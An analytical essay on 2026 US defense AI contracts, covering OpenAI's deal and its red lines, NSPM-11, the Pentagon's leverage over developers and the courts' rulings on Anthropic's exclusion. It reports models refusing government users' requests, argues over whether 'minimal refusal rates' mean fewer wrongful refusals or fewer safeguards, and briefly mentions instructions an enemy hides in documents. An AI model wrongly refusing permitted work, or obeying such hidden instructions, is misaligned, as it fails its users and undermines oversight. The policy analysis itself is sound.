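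That deal, dated February 27, put OpenAI's models on classified networks. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called it "definitely rushed". The Intercept found that the unredacted text provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. The sections on oversight and testing are redacted, but the heading of the testing section still uses the term "OpenAI Mission Models", so the parties kept that category of model, though its definition may have changed.

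On February 28, OpenAI published what it called the relevant contract language. The text allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes, but not to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, or to make other high-stakes decisions that those rules require a person to approve. The department also may not use it for "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. OpenAI summarized these limits as three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

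The contract language is weaker than the red lines. Its limit on weapons applies only where some other rule already requires human control. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but bans no weapon outright, so if the department approved a weapon that picks its own targets, the contract might not keep OpenAI's model out of it. Altman first described the deal as requiring "human responsibility for the use of force", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026), but a commander can be responsible for a weapon without controlling each shot.

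OpenAI also relies on safeguards beyond the contract's wording. It runs the models in the cloud behind its own "safety stack", which includes classifiers, programs that try to recognize forbidden uses. It keeps security-cleared staff involved and says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, and the agreement rules out running models there. This is a strong barrier for a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link, but a weaker one for a weapon with a steady connection or for headquarters software that picks targets and sends them to the weapon.

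The published terms include one testing condition, which cites the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09. It requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" in realistic environments before the department deploys AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. The directive makes the department responsible for this testing, so the contractual duty probably falls on the department and not on OpenAI. The condition could still be useful because the Barrier Removal Board can waive the department's internal rules but presumably can't waive a contract term without OpenAI's consent.

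OpenAI also says the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes can't loosen the limits. The published text supports this most clearly in the sentence on testing, which cites the directive by date. The sentence on human control refers only to "law, regulation, or Department policy" and gives no date, though another part of the contract may supply one.

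The original surveillance limit covered "private information", which might leave out personal data that anyone can buy, such as phone location records. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, after a public backlash, Altman soon went back to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the two sides agreed on an addition. The new text bars the department from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance, including by tracking Americans through commercially acquired data. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

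Nobody had formally signed the addition when Axios reported on it on March 3. In September OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflected the three red lines, but its statement didn't mention the March wording. Because that wording uses "intentionally," it also may not cover information about Americans that the military picks up while watching someone else.

### What the two sides would trade

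Anthropic had asked for contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Klare, Hegseth held that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI. Anthropic gave up the larger deal to keep its limits. The department lost an agreement with a company whose model was already running on its classified networks, and then designated it a supply-chain risk.

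OODA Loop's *What Rights Do AI Companies Have in Government Contracts?* points out that hours later OpenAI announced a deal that it said contained the same two restrictions, while accepting the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had rejected. The department's agreement to this deal makes more sense if it objected mainly to the source of the limits. Most of OpenAI's published limits restate rules that the department already had to follow, whereas Anthropic wanted bans that would hold even if the law allowed the use.

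The March addition fits this explanation less well. In a July 6 letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) wrote that the department regularly acquires commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. A ban on using such data to track Americans may therefore restrict something the department considers lawful. The department accepted the ban days after losing Anthropic, while its replacement deal was being publicly criticized.

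### The agreements of May 1

On May 1 the department announced that eight companies would deploy their technology on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The list includes three of the four suppliers from 2025, counting xAI, which SpaceX had bought. Breaking Defense (2026) noted that the fourth, Anthropic, is missing.

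The announcement gives "lawful operational use" as the purpose of all eight agreements, and Oracle (2026) used nearly the same phrase in its press release. The announcement also praises developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" for the department's missions. It doesn't mention restrictions on use, test results or safety conditions.

The department said it wanted to prevent "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one supplier. This is a sensible goal for any buyer, and it also leaves the next company that asks for special limits with less leverage. Warren cited a New York Times report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations. But the department has fewer alternatives than a list of eight companies suggests. NVIDIA is known mainly for chips and Oracle for databases and cloud services, and Warren wrote that Reflection had yet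 to release a model to the public.

Warren asked for the full text of the agreements and for any changes proposed during the talks. She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether any had received an offer that Anthropic had not, and whether OpenAI's terms had changed since February. She also asked how the department compares the accuracy of different companies' models for a given task.

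The announcement's only evidence of success is that more than 1.3 million of the department's personnel had tried GenAI.mil in five months. This fits the January memorandum, which ties future funding mainly to measures of usage and "mission impact". Heavy usage is some evidence that a tool saves people trouble, but not that its answers are right. An office that wants to protect its budget would also have a reason to use the tool more, whether or not it works well.

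### NSPM-11

President Trump then extended the department's position to all the national security agencies by signing the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5 (Klare dates it to June 6). It orders agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on, or block its use. Companies also may not "materially modify" such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. According to Fudan University, the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, linked this passage directly to the Anthropic dispute.

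As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. The memorandum also covers subcontractors, which matters because the military was getting Claude through Palantir. An agency can grant an exception of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations or testing, but must report it to two of the president's assistants within 30 days.

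Crowell & Moring read the order as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The order's wording is broader, because the policies also include reliability and robustness. A company that kept delivering faulty models could in principle lose its contracts too.

NSPM-11 rescinded President Biden's NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which would include the framework's testing rules for high-impact uses. The new memorandum keeps a general duty to test and leaves the details to later documents. A new governance policy was due by September 3 and standard testing methods by October 3. The methods are to be published only "where appropriate". The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, so outsiders may never be able to compare the old and new rules in full.

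Observers disagreed about whether these changes made policy looser or stricter. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that the memorandum paid "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare considered the memorandum more cautious than the administration's earlier directives, citing its testing duty and its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The ban is weak evidence because agencies were not supposed to conduct such surveillance anyway. The testing duty is better evidence, but how strict it is depends on the testing methods.

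The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09. The new version was to "respect the chain of command," and the department was to review it every year. Crowell & Moring thought the update might radically change the American approach to AI in war. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, noted that the deadline was about to pass. No revised directive appears to have become public since.

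NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the department's position as being that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That overstates the 2023 text, which covers weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. If a new version lowers the testing requirements, OpenAI's contract should still hold the department to the old ones, provided OpenAI is right about the fixed date. The other companies may have similar protection, but the department has not published their agreements.

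### Are refusals and vendor control reliability defects?

The department's own documents suggest that it sees a model as unreliable equipment if the model refuses lawful orders or its maker can switch it off. NSPM-11 defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions", so a refusal can count as a failure, just as a false answer can. Another view of these terms is that the department used its bargaining power to remove safeguards.

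The department's argument is strongest on vendor control. A commander who plans an operation around a model needs it to work the same way on the day, and no one can guarantee that if the developer can disable the model or change it overnight. If the government had to approve material changes, testers could catch a fault like Grok's in July 2025 before it reached military users. The 2025 agreements are not known to have required any notice of changes to a model, so the government was asking for a safety condition it had apparently lacked.

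Refusals are harder to judge, because a lower refusal rate can mean fewer mistaken refusals or fewer safeguards. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks "minimal refusal" probably means "little or no safeguards". The released definition could mean either, because it includes no number and doesn't specify which requests the model should still refuse.

Suppose, for example, that staff send a model 1,000 requests, and it should refuse 50 of them because they are unlawful or come from instructions that an enemy has hidden in a document. The model refuses 45 of those and wrongly refuses 95 legitimate requests, for a refusal rate of 14 percent. The developer could cut the rate to 4.5 percent by eliminating the wrongful refusals. But if the contract capped refusals at 1 percent, the model could refuse only ten requests and would have to carry out at least 40 of the 50 it should refuse. Federal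 testers had already listed Grok's "unsafe compliance" as a fault, so the government doesn't always treat fewer refusals as better.

The lawful-use clause settles who decides what the model is for. It has little to do with reliability in the ordinary sense, since a model with a restrictive usage policy can be just as accurate as one without. The department can reply that a supplier's policy becomes a reliability problem once the supplier enforces it during an operation. That is a good reason to demand notice and a guaranteed period of service, but it doesn't explain why the department could not accept a ban on two uses that was agreed before the work began and that its officers could have planned around.

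The waiver board and the end of NSM-25 fit the critics' view best. Both made it easier for the department to use a model without testing it first, but did not make any model more dependable. The department's best defense is that delay also leads to deaths, and that the old rules let agencies grant waivers too. NSPM-11's testing methods could partly make up for this if they prove demanding.

OpenAI says that under its agreement it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack and can update the classifiers that enforce its red lines. But a classifier that blocks a request prevents a use of the system, and updating it could count as a material modification that needs the government's approval. If NSPM-11 covers only the power to shut down or alter a whole system, OpenAI could go on as before. If it also covers the classifiers, the department would have to renegotiate the protection that OpenAI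 considers stronger than Anthropic's.

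## How much do the AI companies depend on Pentagon money?

The larger AI companies hardly depend on Pentagon money. If the Defense Department had paid Anthropic the full $200 million in equal installments, it would have made up 1.8 percent of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.15 percent a year later. At first the department depended much more on Anthropic than Anthropic did on the department, because in early 2026 Claude was the only frontier AI model running on the military's classified networks, and replacing it took more than six months.

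### Outside options

How much each side in a negotiation can demand depends on its best alternative to the deal, which economists call its outside option. If a developer would gain $20 million more from a contract than from using its engineers and computers elsewhere, it should accept safety conditions that cost it less than $20 million and refuse any that cost more.

The buyer's alternatives matter just as much. In a simple model from the mathematician John Nash, two equally capable negotiators split their combined gain evenly. Suppose, using invented figures, that a contract as first drafted is worth $20 million more to the developer than its best alternative, and $60 million more to the department than its own. The combined gain is $80 million, so each side should get $40 million. The department would therefore have to give up $20 million in value, by paying more or by dropping conditions.

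Then a rival offers a model that is nearly as good. The department's gain from this contract falls to $10 million, the combined gain to $30 million and each side's share to $15 million. The developer now has to give up $5 million, although its finances haven't changed.

Under the model, a company will accept any contract term for enough money, which may be wrong for a company that holds to some limits on principle. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If its account is right, Anthropic had already given up at least as much revenue for a policy as the Pentagon agreement could have paid.

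### What share of revenue was at stake?

Over 24 months, $200 million is $25 million a quarter. As of the latest award data, the department had obligated only about $2 million under each agreement, or $250,000 a quarter over the same 24 months.

Anthropic's revenue figures come from the share prospectus it amended in November 2026, as reported in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Revenue for the first quarter of 2026 is the first-half figure minus the second-quarter figure. OpenAI's figures are less official. It told investors that it took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Bloomberg, puts this at about 2.6 times the figure of a year earlier, which implies about $3.8 billion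 in the third quarter of 2025.

| Company and quarter | Revenue | Share if the department paid the full ceiling | Share from the sum obligated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Q3 2025 | $1.38 billion | 1.8% | 0.018% |
| Anthropic, Q1 2026 | $4.73 billion | 0.53% | 0.005% |
| Anthropic, Q3 2026 | $16.96 billion | 0.15% | 0.0015% |
| OpenAI, Q3 2025 | about $3.8 billion | 0.65% | 0.007% |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | about $6.7 billion | 0.37% | 0.004% |
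| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | $10 billion | 0.25% | 0.0025% |

The first quarter of 2026 matters most for Anthropic, because that is when it refused the department's terms. Anthropic's last row is hypothetical, since the department was already moving off Claude by then. The two companies' shares are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counts all the sales that cloud companies make of its models, while OpenAI counts only its own part of some such sales, as 凤凰网 points out. OpenAI's agreement originally ran for one year, so at signing it could have hoped for $50 million a quarter, only about 1.3 percent of its revenue in the third quarter of 2025.

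In the summer of 2025, Anthropic needed about 13 days to take in $200 million. A year later it needed about 26 hours.

Google's share is even smaller. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of more than $100 billion a quarter in late 2025, so $25 million a quarter was at most 0.025 percent. xAI could be the exception, because it was a much younger business than Google and had far fewer customers than OpenAI. If a company had other sales of $100 million a quarter, a fully paid agreement would supply a fifth of its total revenue. That would give the department real financial leverage, provided xAI expected to receive the full amount. But at the rate the department actually obligated money, the agreement would supply only about 0.25 percent of such a company's revenue.

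Revenue also overstates what a developer would lose by giving up a military contract, because the staff and computing power it uses could serve other customers. Anthropic was short of computing power in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $5 billion on short-term capacity, 25 times the Pentagon ceiling. It also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, so it could afford to lose a customer.

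### What the ceiling leaves out

A company could hope to earn more from the military than the $200 million contract ceiling, which allowed for only $100 million a year. Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation* reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector sales, put annual revenue tied to existing and expected Defense Department contracts at more than $150 million in a March 2026 court statement. The company expected more than $500 million in annual revenue from the whole public sector in 2026, and multiple billions over five years.

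By these figures, the government is a more important customer, but still not a vital one. In the first quarter of 2026, the defense contracts would have amounted to about 0.8 percent of Anthropic's revenue and the whole public sector to about 2.6 percent. The executives were asking a court to stop the government from excluding their company, so they had reason to make the potential losses look large. Their largest estimates concern private customers who might leave because of the exclusion. Those losses would come more from the government's use of its legal powers than from the loss of its business.

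A prototype can also lead to a production contract, and those for defense software can be very large. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026) lists an Army agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion and planned spending of nearly $1.3 billion on Maven Smart System through 2029. A developer that gives up a $2 million prototype may therefore lose a small chance at a contract a thousand times as large. As of early 2026, though, the Pentagon had not offered the frontier AI developers a contract of that size.

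In 2022 the department chose Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to share cloud computing work worth up to $9 billion. An equal split, which is not guaranteed, would give Google $2.25 billion, more than 11 times the ceiling of its AI agreement. If Google feared losing cloud orders in a dispute over AI, the department would have more leverage than the AI agreement alone gives it. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, also has other business with the military, such as launching satellites. But the military needs those launches, so each side can hurt the other.

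Some of the money reaches the developers through other companies. Toh and Ayoub describe a $100 million contest for software that controls drone swarms, in which Applied Intuition plans to use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions. If the department pays Applied Intuition and Applied Intuition pays OpenAI, public contract data will show only the first payment. A developer that loses the department's goodwill could therefore also lose sales that aren't listed under its name in that data.

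Classified work also has value that is harder to measure in dollars. It lets a developer try its models on problems its competitors can't see, and gives it staff with security clearances and approved systems, both of which take a long time to build. It may also reassure banks and foreign governments that the company can protect secrets. Anthropic had been first onto the classified networks, so it held most of this advantage and stood to lose it.

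Working for the military can also drive customers away. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal, the number of people deleting ChatGPT rose 295 percent in a day, and Claude downloads rose 51 percent over the same weekend, according to Sensor Tower data cited by Quartz. The 295 percent figure probably makes the loss look larger than it was, since a large rise in a small daily number can still be a small part of a huge user base. Still, after the public backlash, OpenAI soon went back to the department for stronger wording on domestic surveillance.

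Employees can put similar pressure on a developer. In 2018, Google chose not to renew its Project Maven contract after thousands of employees protested. Skilled AI researchers can easily find other jobs, so a developer may care more about keeping them than about $25 million a quarter.

### The department's share of the market

The Defense Department is by far the largest buyer of AI in the federal government. In *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, Dawson, Denford and Desouza, who track federal contracts, counted 1,743 AI contracts, 1,319 of them with the department. Those accounted for $90.7 billion of the $91.8 billion that agencies might eventually spend, or 98.9 percent. The think tank Brookings reports that only 28 of 441 federal agencies had any AI contracts.

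Most of that $91.8 billion is potential spending. Obligations were $7.2 billion, up from $675 million in 2024. (Brookings gives $355 million for 2024, but the 966 percent growth it reports fits only the $675 million figure.) The $7.2 billion covers all suppliers and every federal AI contract in the count, and Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was more than twice that amount.

Little of this money is for frontier AI models themselves. Dawson and colleagues name Palantir, MITRE, ECS Federal, Booz Allen Hamilton and SAIC as the dominant vendors, and these companies mainly build systems or give technical advice. The four 2025 agreements, with combined ceilings of $800 million, make up less than 1 percent of the department's potential AI spending. The department probably has far more financial leverage over a contractor that sells mainly to the government than over the developer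 whose model the contractor uses.

The military once had much more leverage over an earlier new technology. In the early 1960s, it and the space program bought most of the integrated circuits that American companies made. The chips were expensive and unproven, and ordinary electronics companies could use cheaper parts, but the designers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft's computer were willing to pay for something small and light. A chipmaker whose product failed a military test had few other customers for it, so the buyers could insist on reliability. As prices fell, makers of computers and other commercial equipment bought more chips, and by the end of the decade the military was no longer the main customer.

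With frontier AI, commercial customers came first. Dawson and colleagues cite a projection of $2.52 trillion for worldwide AI spending in 2026, and federal obligations of $7.2 billion are about 0.3 percent of that. This comparison is a little unfair because more than half the worldwide total is for infrastructure such as data centers. The federal share of spending on software and services alone is about 0.7 percent. A developer that loses the Pentagon as a customer still has nearly the whole market left, unlike any maker of integrated circuits in 1962.

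### How far did the department depend on Claude?

Fortune (2026) described Claude in March as the only frontier model running on classified military networks. Grok also had clearance, but staff were not yet using it there. Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. The company had reason to stress its importance, but Emil Michael, the department's top technology official, later said much the same.

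In September Michael said it was a mistake for the Pentagon to have been "solely reliant on one model", with or without a dispute, because any single supplier could fall behind its competitors (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In February and March, the department kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic even after designating the company a supply-chain risk, which also suggests it could not easily have done without Claude.

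Replacing Claude took most of the year. On September 10, more than six months after the break, Michael said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved, and he expected to finish by the end of the month. All the work on Palantir's systems, including Maven, moved "months ago". A threat to drop Claude overnight would therefore have been hard to carry out in February.

The department doesn't seem to have published what the move cost. New software may have been a minor part of the cost. Each office had to connect a different model, adjust its instructions, check that the answers were still good enough and retrain its staff. Some offices presumably worked more slowly during the switch. An office that skipped the checks would have saved time and money, but it would have risked relying on worse answers, a risk that doesn't appear in any budget.

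Michael said the move had "been great". He said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. But he had led the department's side of the dispute, and he cited no test results. Another official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. This official mainly blamed the features GenAI.mil lacked, since staff there could not build AI agents or connect the model to their email. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the department now has worse models.

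### Do more suppliers give the department more leverage?

Having several suppliers probably strengthens the department's position on most contract terms. With OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all on classified networks, the department can give work to a competitor while it argues with one of them. A second switch between suppliers should also be quicker than the first, if the other models are already approved and staff know how to use them. For the same reason, the department could now stop using a model that failed a safety test, and an intelligence office that relied on it would still have others to use.

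But if the department divides its spending among eight companies, each has less to gain from pleasing it. Competition also helps the department most on terms that at least one supplier will accept. OpenAI's acceptance of "all lawful purposes" made it much harder for Anthropic to hold out, but if the department asked for the model weights and every developer refused, having more suppliers wouldn't help. If the department doesn't measure reliability, companies will find it easier to compete on price or permissive terms, because an honest developer with a slightly worse demonstration gets no credit for making fewer errors.

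### Which side did money favor?

When the department made the awards in July 2025, it had a little financial leverage over Anthropic. The award's ceiling was nearly 2 percent of the company's revenue, and production contracts could follow. The department had less leverage over OpenAI, and its leverage over Google came mostly from cloud computing. xAI may well have needed the award more than the other three, because a government customer would help repair its reputation as well as bring in revenue. The department also had four candidates and had hardly begun, so it could have made independent testing a condition and dropped any company that refused.

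By late February 2026, leverage had shifted toward Anthropic. Even a fully paid agreement would have brought in about half a percent of its revenue, while the department had no other frontier model working on its classified networks. Based only on the money and the difficulty of replacing its model, Anthropic was in a position to refuse, and it did. OpenAI was also in a strong position for a few weeks, because the department urgently needed a replacement. That fits OpenAI's account of rejecting the "minimal refusal rates" wording and then signing a larger deal, as well as the March addition on surveillance.

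By September, Anthropic and the Pentagon could each manage without the other. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had more than tripled since the start of the year, and the department had moved nearly all its classified work to other suppliers. Competition on classified networks had left OpenAI in a weaker position than in February, although the Pentagon's money mattered even less to it than before. Google had never needed the money from its AI agreement. SpaceX's purchase of xAI had made the $200 million less important to xAI and SpaceX's wider relationship with the military more important.

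None of this explains why the 2025 agreements have no known test that the models had to pass. A company that gets a small share of its revenue from the Pentagon can easily refuse a condition that is expensive or that it objects to on principle. But a developer that already tests its models would give up little by letting the department test them on 1,000 military questions and tie a payment to the result. If that cost the company $1 million, it would be 4 percent of one quarter's income from a fully paid agreement. It would be half of the $2 million actually obligated, so the department might have had to pay for the test separately or commit more at the start, which it could have afforded with an AI budget of billions of dollars.

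## What legal powers does a defense buyer have over a supplier that refuses?

The government has legal powers even over a developer that hardly needs the Pentagon's money. The Defense Department can exclude a company from its systems as a security risk, end its contracts and keep its products off classified networks. The government can also order a company to supply goods for national defense. In early 2026 the department threatened Anthropic with such an order and then excluded it, but Anthropic didn't accept the department's terms. The department can also keep a model off its networks until the model passes a test, and this more ordinary power is probably more useful for safety testing.

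### Five powers and their limits

None of these powers depends on the size of the contract.

| Power | What triggers it | Procedure | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | A risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system | Consultation, a risk assessment, a written finding that milder measures won't do, notice to Congress | Suppliers and subcontractors for national security systems |
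| Exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | A risk that someone will sabotage or otherwise manipulate the technology | Similar findings, plus notice to the supplier and time to reply, which the agency can postpone in an emergency | Suppliers of information technology to the agency, including through contractors |
| Defense Production Act | A need for goods or services for national defense | A priority order, with no finding that the company did anything wrong | Companies that can supply the item, even if they would rather not |
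| Termination | A right in the contract, or the end of its term | Whatever the contract requires | The company holding that contract |
| Network access | A missing clearance or authorization | A security review and an official's approval | Any product on the department's networks, whoever sells it |

Congress passed the first exclusion law in 2010 because it worried that a global technology industry left military networks open to attack. The law, Section 3252, covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. The secretary must tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they wouldn't work, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law doesn't require the advance notice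 that a contractor gets before ordinary debarment, probably because Congress expected most targets to be hostile foreigners. An exclusion can reach a subcontractor, but it doesn't bind other federal agencies or affect a contractor's unrelated business.

The second law, from 2018, is known as FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713). It is broader than section 3252 because it applies beyond national security systems and its definition of a supply-chain risk covers "any person", not only an adversary. An agency normally has to give the supplier 30 days to respond before it decides, but it can act first if the need is urgent. The department invoked both laws against Anthropic.

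The Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, lets the government require a company to accept an order and fill it ahead of others. It is unclear whether the Pentagon could have used it to get Claude without usage limits. The Commerce Department's rules for such orders generally let a supplier turn down a buyer who won't meet its regular terms of sale, or an order for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term and that an unrestricted Claude was a product it didn't sell. The Pentagon never issued an order, so no court had to decide the question.

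Ending a contract is much simpler and usually requires no finding against the supplier. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the department chose a rarely used statute instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. It isn't clear whether Anthropic's own contracts were canceled. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the department canceled them, but government lawyers argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

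The department controls access before any of these powers apply. Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, and the department must approve each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. Without approval, the model stays off the network even if a contractor such as Palantir offers it.

### From ultimatum to removal order

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use. It kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The dispute over those two came to a head within two weeks:

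- **February 24, 2026:** Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would exclude it as a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.
- **February 26:** Amodei publicly refused.
- **February 27:** President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phaseout for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic.
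- **March 3:** Hegseth signed the formal determination. It relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic.
- **March 4:** Anthropic received notice. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about a possible contract: "I think we are very close here."
- **March 5 or 6:** The department's chief information officer ordered components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California court dates the order to March 5, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes the appeals court's opinion, gives March 6.

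Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile as judgments about security, because it would be odd to exclude a company as a danger when the government must have its product. They make more sense as bargaining moves, since both gave Anthropic a reason to sign.

Anthropic sued on March 9 in two courts, because challenges under FASCSA go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California suspended Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the section 3252 designation. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion.

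### Why did the two courts disagree?

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts such as hidden malicious code. Under that reading, a vendor that openly insists on contract terms, however stubbornly, is not an adversary.

She also found the evidence of danger very weak. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the department's systems. Government lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. But the department tests each version and decides when to install it, and the department offered no evidence that those tests would miss sabotage.

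The department had also skipped required steps. It did not discuss any milder measure in its internal record or its letters to Congress. Its regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael provided the assessment. The government conceded that Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic had no statutory basis.

Lin's most serious finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. In his memorandum, Michael had cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as raising the risk. Lin also held that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before it acted. But she left the department free to choose another AI supplier, and rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

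The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion on September 25, by two votes to one (Nos. 26-1049 and 26-1162). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in Claude. The result depended heavily on one verb. FASCSA covers a risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a system, and the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling it, with no bad motive needed. The test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

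The majority also cited practical examples, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred its use in an ongoing overseas operation. Lin had examined one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and considered it less serious because the agency had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of the government one, and there was no evidence that the agency was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

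Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress wrote FASCSA to stop "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department considers unreasonable is a risk. Because she thought the statute didn't authorize the exclusion, she didn't need to rule on free speech.

The courts disagreed partly because the statutes differ. Section 3252 uses the verb "subvert", which is much harder to read as innocent than the other statute's "manipulate", and only section 3252 requires an adversary. They disagreed more directly about the Constitution. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected speech and that exclusion harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether the speech caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from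 Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the majority's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department acted only when the company turned down a contract term. But Lin noticed that nobody in the department had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the negotiations became public.

Each court is probably right about part of what happened. Hegseth's ultimatum let Anthropic avoid exclusion by signing, which suggests that its refusal was the main cause. A dispute over a contract term is a much weaker explanation for why Trump's order covered civilian agencies with no military role, or why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. Lin had to judge those orders, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

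On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority had found that the notice was prompt and that Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. Anthropic received a letter on March 4 but did not receive the determination itself until March 19, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026).

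The full court had not acted on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings favoring the executive branch. In August, Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's decision too (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Unless the full court intervenes, Anthropic remains excluded under FASCSA despite its victory in California.

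### What did the exclusion cost Anthropic?

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency.

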